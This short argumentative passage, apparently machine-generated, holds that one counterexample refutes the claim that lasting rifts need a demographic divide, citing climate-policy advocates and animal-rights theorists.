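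One clear exception, however it was chosen, is enough to refute the claim that lasting rifts need a demographic divide between the two sides. Western advocates of climate adaptation and of emission cuts came from similar backgrounds and distrusted each other for years. The leading theorists of animal rights were white men with university posts, and they quarrelled for decades.
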